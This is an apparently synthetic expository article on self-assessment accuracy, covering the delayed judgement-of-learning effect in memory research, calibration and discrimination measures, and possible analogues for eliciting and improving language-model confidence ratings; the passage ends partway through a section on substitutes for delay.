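# Delayed judgement, opposing evidence and structured reflection as aids to self-assessment in people and language models

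## Self-assessment and how its accuracy is measured

Self-assessment is a judgement of one's own performance. For example, a student might predict whether she will remember a word next week, or a language model, a program trained to produce text, might give a percentage when a user asks how sure it is of its answer. Psychologists study such judgements as part of metacognition, the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking, and call the part that concerns memory metamemory. People and models both tend to overrate themselves. In people, the size of the error depends on when and how they make the judgement, and psychologists have spent decades looking for conditions that reduce it.

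*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, May 2026) mainly tests whether a language model's ratings of effort and ability predict its errors better than its ratings of confidence do. In two sentences of an appendix on future work, it also suggests adapting three strategies that help people assess themselves: delaying the judgement, explicitly considering opposing evidence, and structured reflection prompts. It offers two possible analogues for models. A researcher could have the model deliberate over several dimensions before it gives a final rating, or could ask for one rating before the task and another after it. The first is a kind of structured reflection, but the second corresponds to none of the three human strategies, so delay and opposing evidence have no analogue.

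For the human strategies, Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite only *Metamemory* (1990), a chapter by the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens, which offers little support. In one paragraph, Nelson and Narens use preliminary, unpublished results to argue that people predict their long-term recall better if they wait a little after studying. Neither their framework nor their discussion of method deals with opposing evidence or structured reflection. The closest they came to a reflection prompt was trying several times to get people to consider how many others would know an answer before judging whether they knew it themselves, which did not improve accuracy. Giving people the actual figures raised accuracy from 0.40 to 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the figures alone, with no human judgement added, scored 0.55. The case for the three strategies therefore has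 to rest on other experiments. The chapter does provide the vocabulary psychologists still use to describe the problem.

### Monitoring and control

Nelson and Narens divide thinking into two levels. The object level does the work, such as reading, memorising or searching memory, and the meta-level keeps a continually updated model of that work. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level, and control is the flow in the other direction, by which the meta-level starts, continues or stops an activity. Koriat (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, illustrates the two levels with a student who reads and memorises for an exam while keeping track of how it is going. The student is monitoring when they notice that they haven't learned a chapter, and exercising control when they go back to it.

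Inaccurate monitoring leads to poor control of study. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, people were told to study each item until they were certain they would recall it, but they later recalled 49% of the items. Presumably they stopped studying when the material felt learned, and that feeling was wrong about half the time.

Good monitoring does not guarantee good control, because a system can receive accurate information about its errors and still not adjust its behaviour. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a set of tests for language models, builds on this point. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result across nine models. Higher self-ratings went with higher accuracy, but the models did not consistently reason for longer on the problems they had rated low. Delay, opposing evidence and structured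 reflection are all meant to improve monitoring. Even if they make self-ratings more accurate, a person or system still has to act on those ratings.

Nelson and Narens also treat people's reports about themselves as behaviour to compare with an objective outcome. This is like studying a telescope to find out where it distorts, instead of taking the view through it at face value. The same approach suits language models because it leaves open whether a model introspects at all. Bhattacharyya and colleagues explicitly adopt it, treating a model's ratings as signals that may or may not predict failure and staying agnostic about the mechanism that produces them.

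### When each judgement is made

Suppose a learner studies the pair "Finland – Helsinki" and takes a test on it a week later. She can assess herself at several points, and psychologists have a separate name for each judgement.

| Point in time | Judgement | What she estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Before study | Ease of learning | How hard the pair will be to learn |
| During or after study | Judgement of learning (JOL) | Whether she will remember it on the later test |
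| At the test, with no answer produced | Feeling of knowing | Whether she knows the answer or would recognise it |
| After answering | Retrospective confidence | Whether the answer she gave is right |

Nelson and Narens use the term JOL only for items that the person can currently recall. Later usage is looser, and *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others* (Wei, Soderstrom and Meade, 2025) applies the term to any estimate of how likely one is to remember something. Nelson and Narens report that the three forward-looking judgements correlate only weakly with one another, and that JOLs predict later recall better than ease-of-learning judgements do. Wei and colleagues note that retrospective confidence is more accurate than JOLs. This is to be expected, because the person has already tried to produce the answer when they make a retrospective judgement.

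A language model answering a question in ordinary use has no study phase, so the first two rows of the table have no obvious counterpart. The last row corresponds exactly to a retrospective rating, which the model gives after it has answered. A prospective rating, which the model gives before it attempts the task, is closest to a feeling of knowing. It particularly resembles the very fast judgement that Nelson and Narens place at the start of a memory search, as when a quiz contestant presses the buzzer before the answer has come to mind. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in roughly this way, adding "functional" to avoid claiming that models have feelings.

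Recent papers on language models use the term "judgment of learning" (JOL) less carefully than memory research does. Cao and colleagues apply it to a model's rating of its finished answer, as does Sahil Kale in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Beyond Calibration* (2026). Memory researchers would call that rating retrospective confidence, because it concerns an answer already given and involves no later test. Other papers keep the original meaning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) uses the term for monitoring one's progress while learning something new. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) uses it for predictions of future memory performance, a task at which the GPT models in the studies it reviews largely failed.

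This distinction matters because the best-known finding about delay concerns JOLs in the original sense. In those experiments, JOLs were more accurate when there was a delay between studying an item and predicting whether one would remember it. The experiments did not test a pause before rating a finished answer, but someone who knows the finding and then reads about a language model's JOLs could easily conclude that such a pause should help.

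### How to obtain a model's confidence

Researchers usually obtain a person's self-assessment by asking for it, but there are at least four ways to obtain a language model's, and they can give quite different results for the same answer.

Language models can also be asked how confident they are, and the confidence they state is called verbalised confidence. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale first shows the model a problem, tells it not to solve it, and asks for the probability that it would succeed. After the model has answered, Kale shows it the problem and the answer in a second prompt and asks for the probability that the answer is correct. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it works with commercial models that outsiders can reach only through an interface.

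A second method uses token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every candidate. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens, so that the score does not depend on the answer's length. Fu and colleagues instead prompt the model with a yes-or-no question about whether it can answer, and compare the probabilities of the two replies:

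confidence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The third method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the output, and see how far the answers agree. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) draw ten answers per question. Confidence is high if, say, nine of the ten mean the same thing, and low if the answers have many different meanings.

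Finally, a researcher can train a hidden-state probe. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state. The researcher records hidden states for questions whose outcomes are known and fits a small classifier to predict from them whether the answer is right. In *Future Confidence Distillation*, Kale uses the linear version:

P(correct) = σ(w · h + b)

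Here h is the hidden state, w and b are values fitted to the data, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A probe requires access to the model's internals and graded answers.

The evidence suggests that the four methods are not even rough substitutes for one another. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence, agreement among samples and a probe in five small Qwen models. The rank correlation between stated confidence and the other two signals was only 0.086. Stated confidence was also inconsistent across formats. The researchers elicited it as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering, with a penalty for errors, and passing. The highest correlation between any two formats was 0.25. Of 15,000 numerical ratings, 13,121 were 90 or above, but in about a quarter of those cases the same model passed when it had the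 option.

Token probabilities have a similar weakness. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only the text that came before it. The answer's probability separated right answers from wrong ones little better than guessing when it was computed after the question alone, but better than stated confidence when it was computed after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the two methods therefore depended on the preceding text, which many papers do not report.

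Probes are often more accurate than a model's stated confidence. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a forecasting model had about half the calibration error of the model's stated probabilities, 0.044 against 0.093. Part of this gap may come from ordinary recalibration, which adjusts ratings by a formula fitted to past results, because the probe was fitted to graded answers and the stated probabilities were not. A probe may also respond more to the type of question than to anything specific to the model. Ghosh and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether sampled answers would agree. On factual questions, at the layer where the probe first became useful, a classifier that used only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe in nine of eleven cases.

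Bhattacharyya and colleagues' proposal concerns stated ratings, and any strategy of this kind in practice changes the prompt. Ratings shift considerably when only the response format changes, so a modest gain from a new prompt needs to be compared with the gain or loss from an arbitrary rewording. Without that comparison, we cannot tell whether the reflection had any effect.

### Calibration and discrimination

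Ratings can be accurate in two senses. Calibration, which psychologists also call absolute accuracy, is how closely the ratings match the actual rate of success. If they are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers rated 0.8 should be right. Discrimination, which psychologists call resolution or relative accuracy, is how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, however high or low the ratings are overall. Wei and colleagues give an example of each. A student who predicts a score of 70% and gets 80% is underconfident by ten points, so the prediction is poorly calibrated. A student who gives item A a 60% chance and item B a 50% chance, and then remembers A but not B, has discriminated correctly between them. Nelson and Narens pointed out in 1990 that confidence can have perfect relative accuracy and still be too high.

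The standard measures of discrimination both start from pairs. Take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer. Let C be the number of pairs in which the right answer has the higher rating, D the number in which the wrong answer does, and T the number of ties. Then:

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

AUROC = (C + T/2) / (C + D + T)

Gamma is the usual measure in memory research, where Nelson did much to establish it. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Research on language models usually uses AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

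Gamma and AUROC differ only in how they treat ties, but the difference can be large. Suppose that five of ten answers are right, and a person rates every answer 0.9 except for one wrong answer, which they rate 0.7. Gamma ignores the ties and is 1, while AUROC is 0.60. Figures from the two literatures are not directly comparable, especially when people or models use only a few points of the scale, as they often do.

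Gamma can also fall below 1 when a learner has perfect insight into her memory. Spellman, Bloomfield and Bjork (2008), in *Measuring Memory and Metamemory*, imagine a learner who studies sixty words, ten each with a recall probability of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%, and rates every word at its true probability. She recalls some words rated 20% and fails to recall some rated 80%, which lowers her gamma to 0.84 according to Spellman and colleagues (counting the pairs gives 0.85). Gamma also depends on how much the items differ. In one study that Nelson and Narens describe, it was 0.00 for items next to each other in a person's own ranking and 0.77 for the top item against the bottom one. A low gamma may therefore reflect poor self-knowledge or just items that were much alike.

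For calibration, the common measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into groups with similar ratings, often ten or fifteen bins of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |cₖ − aₖ|

N is the number of answers, nₖ the number in group k, cₖ their average rating and aₖ the share of them that are right. The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between each rating pᵢ and its outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

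Brier = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. The Brier score mixes the two kinds of accuracy, but it can be taken apart again. When all ratings within a group are equal, and a is the overall share of right answers,

Brier = Σ (nₖ/N)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term is calibration error. The second, resolution, grows as the groups differ more in accuracy. The third depends only on how many answers are right.

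A small example shows how much these measures can differ. Of ten answers, five are right. Four right and two wrong answers are rated 0.9, and one right and three wrong answers are rated 0.7. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 25 pairs, with 12 in the correct order, 2 in the wrong order and 11 tied. AUROC is therefore 17.5/25, or 0.70, and gamma is 10/14, or 0.71. But the ratings are far too high, since answers rated 0.9 are right 67% of the time and those rated 0.7 are right 25% of the time. ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.233 + 0.4 × 0.45, or 0.32.

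Now lower every rating by 0.3, without looking at a single answer.

| Ratings | AUROC | Gamma | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.322 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.220 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0.50 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.250 |

ECE drops by more than two thirds and the Brier score by almost a third, while AUROC and gamma do not change. The Brier score improves only because its first term falls from 0.114 to 0.012; resolution remains 0.042. A strategy can therefore cut overconfidence substantially without improving anyone's knowledge of which answers are wrong. The last row shows the extreme case, where rating every answer 0.5 gives perfect calibration in this example but no information about any particular answer.

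Which kind of accuracy matters depends on how the ratings are used. If a hospital sends the least certain 40% of a model's answers to a doctor, subtracting 0.3 from every rating doesn't change which answers the doctor sees. The subtraction matters a great deal if a patient reads the rating as a probability, but it requires only a formula and some past results. A prompt that makes a model reflect uses extra computation on every question, so it should achieve something the formula cannot.

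Real data show the same split between calibration and resolution. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence, agreement among samples and a probe on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Stated confidence had the lowest ECE, at 0.033, compared with 0.068 for agreement. But agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence and a better Brier score, 0.147 compared with 0.171. Stated confidence looked well calibrated largely because, after recalibration, it stayed close to the overall success rate. It never rose above 0.50 in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and for the probe it was 0.034 with ten bins and 0.050 with fifteen.

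Self-assessment is harder to measure when a strategy changes the answers as well as the ratings. After Fu and colleagues trained seven models on new facts, all seven answered more questions correctly, but AUROC fell in six, in one case from 0.74 to 0.52. The M-ratio, a measure from psychology that Liu and colleagues describe in their survey, is meant to allow for differences in task performance. It divides the sensitivity of the confidence ratings by the sensitivity of the answers, and equals 1 when the ratings reflect all the information that went into the answers. It generally requires a constrained format such as multiple choice, so it is less useful for open-ended questions. For those, the cleaner test is to hold the answers fixed and let only the ratings vary.

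## Why people judge their memory better after a delay

People who have just studied a list of word pairs are poor at predicting which ones they will remember, but a minute or so later they are much better, even without further study. Psychologists call this the delayed judgment-of-learning (JOL) effect. *Study techniques differentially influence the delayed judgment-of-learning accuracy of adolescent children* (Hughes, Taylor and Thomas, 2018) describes delay as perhaps the most effective and reliable way to make JOLs more accurate. Psychologists still disagree about why it works. Waiting may give people better information about their own memory, or judging may change the memory so that the prediction comes true.

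### The basic experiment

Thomas Nelson and John Dunlosky first reported the effect in 1991. Their participants studied word pairs one at a time. To collect a JOL, the experimenters showed the first word of a pair (the cue) and asked how likely the participant was to recall the second (the target) on a later test. They asked about some pairs immediately after study and about others after the participant had seen about ten more items. Everyone then took the same test, trying to recall the target for each cue. Krasnoff and Souza (2024), in *I remember it now, so I'll remember it later*, give the correlation between JOLs and recall as 0.38 for immediate judgements and 0.90 for delayed ones.

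These correlations are gammas, which are easier to interpret as proportions. The share of untied comparisons that a person orders correctly is (1 + gamma) / 2. When a participant gave different ratings to a pair she later recalled and a pair she forgot, the recalled pair had the higher rating about 69% of the time with immediate judgements and about 95% of the time with delayed ones.

Dunlosky and Nelson (1994), in *Does the Sensitivity of Judgments of Learning … Depend on When the JOLs Occur?*, used the same method to test whether people notice which ways of studying work. In their first experiment, 36 students saw pairs such as "ocean – tree" for ten seconds each. On-screen instructions told them to imagine the two things interacting for half of the pairs and to repeat the pair aloud for the other half. For each JOL, the students saw only the first word, "ocean –", and rated their confidence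 that they would recall the second word in about ten minutes, choosing from six values between 0 and 100. They made half of the ratings immediately after studying the pair and the other half at least 30 seconds later.

In the second experiment, 56 students saw pairs for four seconds at a time. Some pairs appeared once, some twice in a row, and some twice with eight other presentations in between. Delaying the judgement improved gamma in all three conditions.

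| How students studied the pairs | Gamma, immediate JOLs | Gamma, delayed JOLs |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining the two things interacting | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Repeating the pair aloud | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| Seeing it once | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| Seeing it twice in a row | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Seeing it twice, spaced apart | 0.14 | 0.71 |

Delayed ratings predicted recall much better than immediate ones. Among the pairs that students had repeated aloud, they recalled 96% of those with a delayed rating of 100 and 3% of those with a delayed rating of 0. They recalled only 38% of those with an immediate rating of 80, but 12% of those with an immediate rating of 0.

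Delay also improved calibration. Students recalled more than half of the pairs they had pictured and about a quarter of those they had repeated. The delayed ratings were higher than the immediate ones for pictured pairs and lower for repeated pairs. For both kinds of pair, the delayed ratings were within the margin of error of actual recall and the immediate ratings were not. Subtracting a fixed amount from every immediate rating could not have produced this result, because the ratings for pictured pairs had to rise while those for repeated pairs had to fall.

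The second experiment suggests that delaying judgements could help students choose how to study. Students recalled pairs better when repetitions were spaced than when they came in a row (49% versus 38% for pairs with immediate JOLs, and 55% versus 46% for pairs with delayed ones). Their immediate ratings did not differ between the two methods, so a student relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the better one. Their delayed ratings were slightly but reliably higher for the spaced pairs. These results count against earlier researchers' suspicion that people cannot monitor the effects of such study methods.

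Many other experiments have found the same effect. A 2011 meta-analysis by Matthew Rhodes and Sarah Tauber combined 112 effect sizes from 4,554 participants. Hughes and colleagues report that its mean gamma was 0.77 for delayed JOLs and 0.42 for immediate ones. This means people got almost nine in ten comparisons right after a delay, against about seven in ten without one. The gap is smaller than in the 1991 experiment but still large. According to Krasnoff and Souza, accuracy improved substantially whatever the length of the delay, usually one to ten minutes. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come early, and a longer wait may add little.

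### The answer has to be out of sight

Waiting helps little if people can see the answer when they judge their memory. In 1992 Dunlosky and Nelson compared a prompt that showed only the cue with one that showed both the cue and the answer. All 45 participants were more accurate after a delay when the prompt showed only the cue, but delay had little or no effect when it showed both.

In 2003 researchers at Columbia University reported an experiment in which 36 students made all their JOLs after a delay, seeing only the cue for half of the pairs and both words for the other half. Gamma was 0.72 with the cue alone and 0.43 with both words. The second figure is almost the same as Rhodes and Tauber's average for immediate judgements, so seeing the answer appears to have cancelled the benefit of waiting.

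*Illusions of Competence in Monitoring One's Knowledge During Study* (Koriat and Bjork, 2005) traces the problem to a mismatch between studying and being tested. People often judge their learning while looking at information that they will have to supply on the test. If they fail to allow for this, they feel more competent than they are. When a student reads flashcards with both sides visible, for example, each answer seems obvious, but she has not found out whether she could have produced it.

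### Three explanations

Nelson and Dunlosky explained the effect by distinguishing short-term memory, which typically lasts no more than about 30 seconds, from long-term memory. Immediately after study, the target is still in short-term memory, so it comes to mind easily whether or not the person will remember it later. Once the short-term trace has faded, the person has to recall the target from long-term memory, as they will on the test, so the attempt is a better guide to the result. On this dual-memory account, clearing short-term memory by other means should help as much as waiting does, and the benefit should disappear if something puts the target back into short-term memory, such as showing the whole pair.

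Spellman and Bjork (1992), in *When Predictions Create Reality*, offered a different explanation. Nelson and Dunlosky's participants had said that they silently tried to recall the target before rating it, and retrieving something from memory is known to strengthen it. People therefore give high ratings to the pairs they can retrieve and, by retrieving them, make them easier to remember later. The pairs they can't retrieve get low ratings and no such practice, so the difference in memory between the two groups grows before the test. On this account, the ratings look more accurate because making them changes the memories they are meant to predict, and the advantage should disappear if every pair gets the same practice.

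For example, a learner might make delayed judgements on ten pairs, retrieving five of the targets and rating those pairs high and the other five low. Without any benefit from practice, she would recall three of the high-rated pairs and one of the low-rated ones. Comparing each recalled pair with each forgotten one gives 12 comparisons in the right order and 2 in the wrong order, with the rest tied, so gamma is 10/14, or 0.71. If practice lets her recall one more of the high-rated pairs, the counts become 16 and 1, and gamma rises to 15/17, or 0.88, even though her ratings are the same.

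Other psychologists explain the effect by the similarity between the judgement and the test. A learner who sees "ocean –" after a delay and searches her memory for the second word is doing almost exactly what she will do in the test. If similarity means using the same mental processes, this explanation is hard to separate from the dual-memory account, since on both accounts people should judge by trying to retrieve the target from long-term memory. A narrower version is that the prompt for the judgement should match the prompt for the test. The basic experiment counts against this version, because immediate and delayed judgements used identical prompts but differed greatly in accuracy. Dunlosky and Nelson concluded in 1997 that the similarity of the prompts was not the main influence on accuracy.

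### Evidence for the role of short-term memory

If traces in short-term memory mislead people, clearing them should improve judgements even without a long wait. Bui and colleagues tested this by giving people secondary tasks, such as mathematics problems, between study and judgement. *A Review of Judgments of Learning and Executive Functions in Spaced Learning* reports that immediate judgements were about as accurate as delayed ones only when these tasks were demanding enough. A pause seems to help less when people can keep thinking about the answer. This fits the dual-memory account well but does not exclude the self-fulfilling one, because retrieving a word after a demanding distraction is also better practice than repeating a word still in mind.

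Krasnoff and Souza tested the dual-memory account's other claim, that immediate judgements reflect short-term memory. They use the related term working memory, which means the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Thirty students saw 200 coloured objects in sequences of two or four. After each sequence, they rated how well they would remember the colours in a later test, then reproduced the colours from working memory. The later test covered all 200 objects.

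When tested immediately, students reproduced colours less accurately from the four-object sequences than from the shorter ones, but sequence length made no difference on the later test. They still gave higher ratings to objects from the shorter sequences, and their ratings correlated more strongly with immediate than with later performance. The researchers found the same pattern with word pairs. People asked to predict what they will remember later seem to report, at least partly, what they can remember now.

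This bears on an older dispute about whether people can sense the strength of their memories directly. Many psychologists, following Asher Koriat, hold that people infer it from cues such as how easily a word comes to mind. On that view, delay works because it replaces poor cues with better ones. Krasnoff and Souza argue that direct access to memory could also explain the effect, if people draw on working memory immediately after study and on long-term memory later. They acknowledge that their experiments do not show which view is right, but on both views people judge from different information after a delay.

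### Does the judgement change the memory?

The Columbia researchers tested the self-fulfilling account by briefly showing people the complete pair after each judgement. This second look could not affect the rating, but it gave people another chance to learn the pairs they had failed to retrieve. If delayed judgements look more accurate only because some pairs get practice and others do not, the second look should eliminate their advantage over immediate ones.

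In one experiment, 40 students judged their memory of some pairs immediately and of others after a delay, always from the cue alone. They then saw either the cue again or the whole pair for two seconds.

| What students saw after the judgement | Gamma, immediate JOLs | Gamma, delayed JOLs |
|---|---|---|
| The cue again | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| The whole pair | 0.43 | 0.53 |

The usual effect appeared when students saw only the cue, but when they saw the whole pair, the difference between immediate and delayed judgements was no longer statistically reliable. After delayed judgements, the second look improved recall of the pairs that students had rated low but not of those they had rated high, as the self-fulfilling account predicts. The researchers concluded that the whole effect comes from changes in memory, and that people do not become better at monitoring.

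That conclusion seems too strong, because the second look would reduce gamma even if the learner's judgements had been excellent. In the example above, the learner recalled four of the five pairs she had rated high and one of the five she had rated low, for a gamma of 0.88. Suppose she then gets a second look and learns two more of the low-rated pairs. Now 8 comparisons are in the right order and 3 are in the wrong order, so gamma falls to 5/11, or 0.45, even though her judgements reflected her memory well when she made them.

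The researchers anticipated this kind of reply. They argued that practice explains both the delayed-JOL effect and the effect of the second look, whereas an explanation based on better monitoring needs an additional mechanism for the second look. They also pointed out that gamma and recall were similar whether students saw the answer before or after judging. The appeal to simplicity is fair, but the additional mechanism is only that people learn from seeing a pair again, which nobody disputes.

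If delayed judgements give people useful practice, they might also improve recall. *The effect of delayed judgments of learning on retention* (Tekin and Roediger, 2021) summarises Rhodes and Tauber's comparison of recall after delayed and immediate judgements of learning, which covered 98 effect sizes. The average benefit of delay was 0.08 standard deviations. It was 0.03 when people saw only the cue, which is the condition that makes judgements more accurate, and 0.70 when they saw the whole pair, which let them study it again.

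These figures suggest that the practice is weak, but they do not refute the self-fulfilling account. It predicts better recall only for the pairs that people successfully retrieve, and people retrieve fewer after a delay, so the gains and losses could cancel out. In the Columbia experiment without a second look at the pair, overall recall was 40% after delayed judgements and 41% after immediate ones, but students recalled more of the pairs they had rated high after a delay than of those they had rated high immediately. Better monitoring would produce the same pattern, since students would give their high ratings to the pairs they really knew. Immediate judgements can also affect recall, which makes them an imperfect baseline.

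Tekin and Roediger therefore compared delayed JOLs with restudy and retrieval practice. In their first experiment, 164 students studied 60 word pairs, then restudied them, practised recalling the targets, or made delayed JOLs with or without the target in view. On a test two days later, students who had made JOLs from the cue alone did not reliably differ in recall from those who had restudied or practised recall. In two further experiments, delayed JOLs consistently led to poorer recall than retrieval practice. Students also responded faster when they only had to make a JOL than when they had to recall the target as well.

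Tekin and Roediger conclude that only some delayed JOLs involve a real attempt to retrieve the answer. Sometimes people cut the search short. Son and Metcalfe (2005), in *Judgments of learning*, also used response times to question the idea that people always start by trying to retrieve the target. When they told people to do so, lower JOLs took longer. They argue that JOLs made without this instruction involve a two-stage process. If people often skip or shorten the search, they get less of the retrieval practice on which the self-fulfilling account depends. The original dual-memory account would then have to change too, because it also assumes that people silently try to retrieve the answer.

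### Making the retrieval attempt visible

Silent retrieval is difficult to study, so some researchers ask people to attempt recall openly before they give a rating. Nelson and colleagues introduced one such method, pre-judgement recall and monitoring, in 2004. Koriat and Maayan (2005) used a similar procedure and explain that it lets researchers divide the accuracy of judgements of learning into components, for instance by separating comparisons between a retrieved item and an unretrieved one from comparisons between two retrieved items.

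This division shows whether people base their judgements on more than whether they recalled the answer. In an early experiment by Nelson and Dunlosky, gamma among items that participants had already recalled aloud was positive but only moderate, so people can partly tell which of the answers they recall now they will still remember later. However, much of the very high accuracy of delayed JOLs probably comes from whether people could produce the answer at all.

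Hughes and Thomas (2022), in *When Memory and Metamemory Align*, analysed data from 99 students who learned 40 word pairs and returned two days later. For each pair, they tried to recall the target and then estimated their chance of picking it out from four options. These judgements of learning (JOLs) were more accurate when students could retrieve more of the targets. One possible reason is that failing to retrieve a word is weaker evidence than succeeding, since people sometimes later recall or recognise a word they could not produce at first. Learners who retrieve very little may also fall back on less reliable cues. Delay therefore works best when people have learned enough to retrieve at least some of the material.

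Delay may simply change how people use the rating scale. In Dunlosky and Nelson's first experiment, 31 of 36 students gave more delayed ratings at the ends of the scale than in the middle when judging the pairs they had pictured. Most did the opposite when judging immediately. Using the ends of the scale more could raise gamma without any gain in knowledge, because gamma ignores ties and people order items more reliably when they consider them very different.

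Weaver and Kelemen (1997), in *Judgments of Learning at Delays*, found a similar shift toward the ends of the scale, but their Monte Carlo simulations, which generate large numbers of random results, showed that it contributed negligibly to the effect. Students also recalled more than 90% of the items they rated 100 under both study methods. If they had merely pushed their moderate ratings to the ends, many of those items would have been wrong. They used the ends of the scale more because trying to retrieve the items had given them good reason to be more certain.

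### Where delay helps less

Most of this evidence comes from tests in which people study word pairs and then have to recall the second word. Thiede and Dunlosky (1994), in *Delaying Students' Metacognitive Monitoring Improves Their Accuracy in Predicting Their Recognition Performance*, found that delay also helps people predict whether they will recognise a pair, but these predictions were less accurate than predictions of recall. Guessing partly explains the difference. Someone who has forgotten a word and gives it a low rating still has a one-in-four chance of guessing it from four options, and a correct guess lowers their measured accuracy even though the rating was sensible.

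The accuracy of judgements of learning (JOLs) can be close to chance even when people make them after a delay and from the cue alone. Hughes and colleagues tested these JOLs in 85 children aged 11 and 12, who studied 16 weakly related word pairs, made their judgements after a five-minute drawing task, and then took a four-option test. Gamma was 0.16 for those who had read each pair twice, for one second each time, and 0.06 for those who had thought of a linking word when they saw the pair a second time. Those who had practised recall did better than those who had only read the pairs. No group made immediate JOLs, so the experiment does not show how much the delay helped.

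The benefit of delay also depends on the material. In *Metamemory Cues and Monitoring Accuracy*, Kelemen (2000) asked students to learn lists of items grouped by category. In the first experiment, which asked for predictions in the standard way, judgements made at least 30 seconds after study were no more accurate than immediate ones.

People expect to remember words in large type better than words in small type, although type size generally makes no difference to recall. *Do delayed judgements of learning reduce metamemory illusions?* (Luna, Martín-Luengo and Albuquerque, 2018) combined 28 experiments on this illusion and found that delay reduced it but did not eliminate it. So even after a delay, people do not judge their memory entirely by what they can retrieve.

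Texts add a difficulty because they have no single target to recall. A reader asked how well she understood a chapter may remember a few phrases and take that as a sign of understanding. In the early 2000s, Keith Thiede and colleagues had some readers write a short summary or a few keywords for each text before rating their comprehension. Those who wrote after a delay judged their comprehension more accurately than those who wrote immediately or not at all. The likely reason is similar to the one for word pairs. Immediately after reading, people can draw on wording still fresh in memory, but later they depend more on the general meaning, which comprehension tests also require.

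The delay and the writing task probably both matter. Someone who only waits before giving a rating may never test what she remembers, whereas writing a summary forces her to. More accurate judgement is also a separate benefit from better learning, as the title of a 2023 study, *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts*, indicates.

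## What could play the part of delay in a language model

Making a language model wait has no effect on its rating. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) point out in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that a model's internal state at any point in a text depends only on the tokens that come before it. If the text is the same, the model is in the same state whether it is asked for a rating after a second or after a week. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) gives an example from legal judgement. A forced delay makes people stick more closely to the wording of a rule, but researchers can vary a model's thinking time only by changing how much text it may generate before it answers.

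An answer from fifty messages ago is still in the model's context, the text it receives as input, unless software has removed it. It does not fade with time as a short-term memory trace does. Models can get worse at using the context as it grows, and *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models, like people, remember less when they have more to remember. But this effect depends on the amount of material, not on time. In people, delay seems to weaken misleading information more than useful information, and there is no reason to expect a longer context to do the same in models. A substitute for delay in a model therefore has to change what is in the context or how it is presented.

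### Judgements of learning by language models

A literal copy of the human experiment would have a model study some material, predict what it would remember, and take a test later. The best-known experiment on JOLs in language models instead tested whether models could predict people's memory. In *Judgments of learning distinguish humans from large language models in predicting memory* (Huff and Ulakci, 2025), 78 people read pairs of sentences. The second was always a garden-path sentence, which misleads the reader at first, such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house." People rated how memorable that sentence was from 1 to 10 and later took a recognition test. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o rated the same sentences, 100 times per pair. People's ratings predicted their recognition, but none of the models' ratings reliably predicted it.

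The models in this study predicted human memory, and nobody tested the models' own memory. In their survey, Liu and colleagues mistakenly say that the models predicted their own future memory. The comparison between people and models was also uneven, because a person's rating can reflect how well that person understood the sentence, which the models had no information about.

The estimates are too imprecise to show that the models did worse than people. When the two sentences were on the same topic, the slope relating ratings to recognition was 0.167 for people and 0.045 for GPT-4o, but the 95% interval for GPT-4o ran from −0.159 to 0.248, which includes the human figure. The intervals for the other two models also include the human figure, and when the topics differed, the intervals for all three models included the corresponding human figure. In July 2026, Liu and colleagues cited no replication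 and said it was unclear whether the result extends to newer GPT models or to other companies' models. The experiment provides no evidence about delay because the models gave every rating with the sentence in view.

### Four substitutes and one example

In ordinary use a model has no study phase, so a substitute for delay has to come between the model's answer and its rating of that answer. Suppose a user asks what year the Suez Canal opened, and the model answers 1859, the year digging began. The correct year is 1869. There are at least four ways to change the model's context before it rates its answer.

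| Procedure | What the context contains at the time of rating |
|---|---|
| Ordinary rating | The question, "1859" as the model's own reply, and a request for a rating |
| Unrelated text | The same, but with several paragraphs about beekeeping before the request |
| Fresh conversation, answer hidden | The question and a request for the chance of answering it correctly; "1859" appears nowhere |
| New attempt | The question, "1859", and a second answer from a separate conversation, which might be 1869 or 1859 again |
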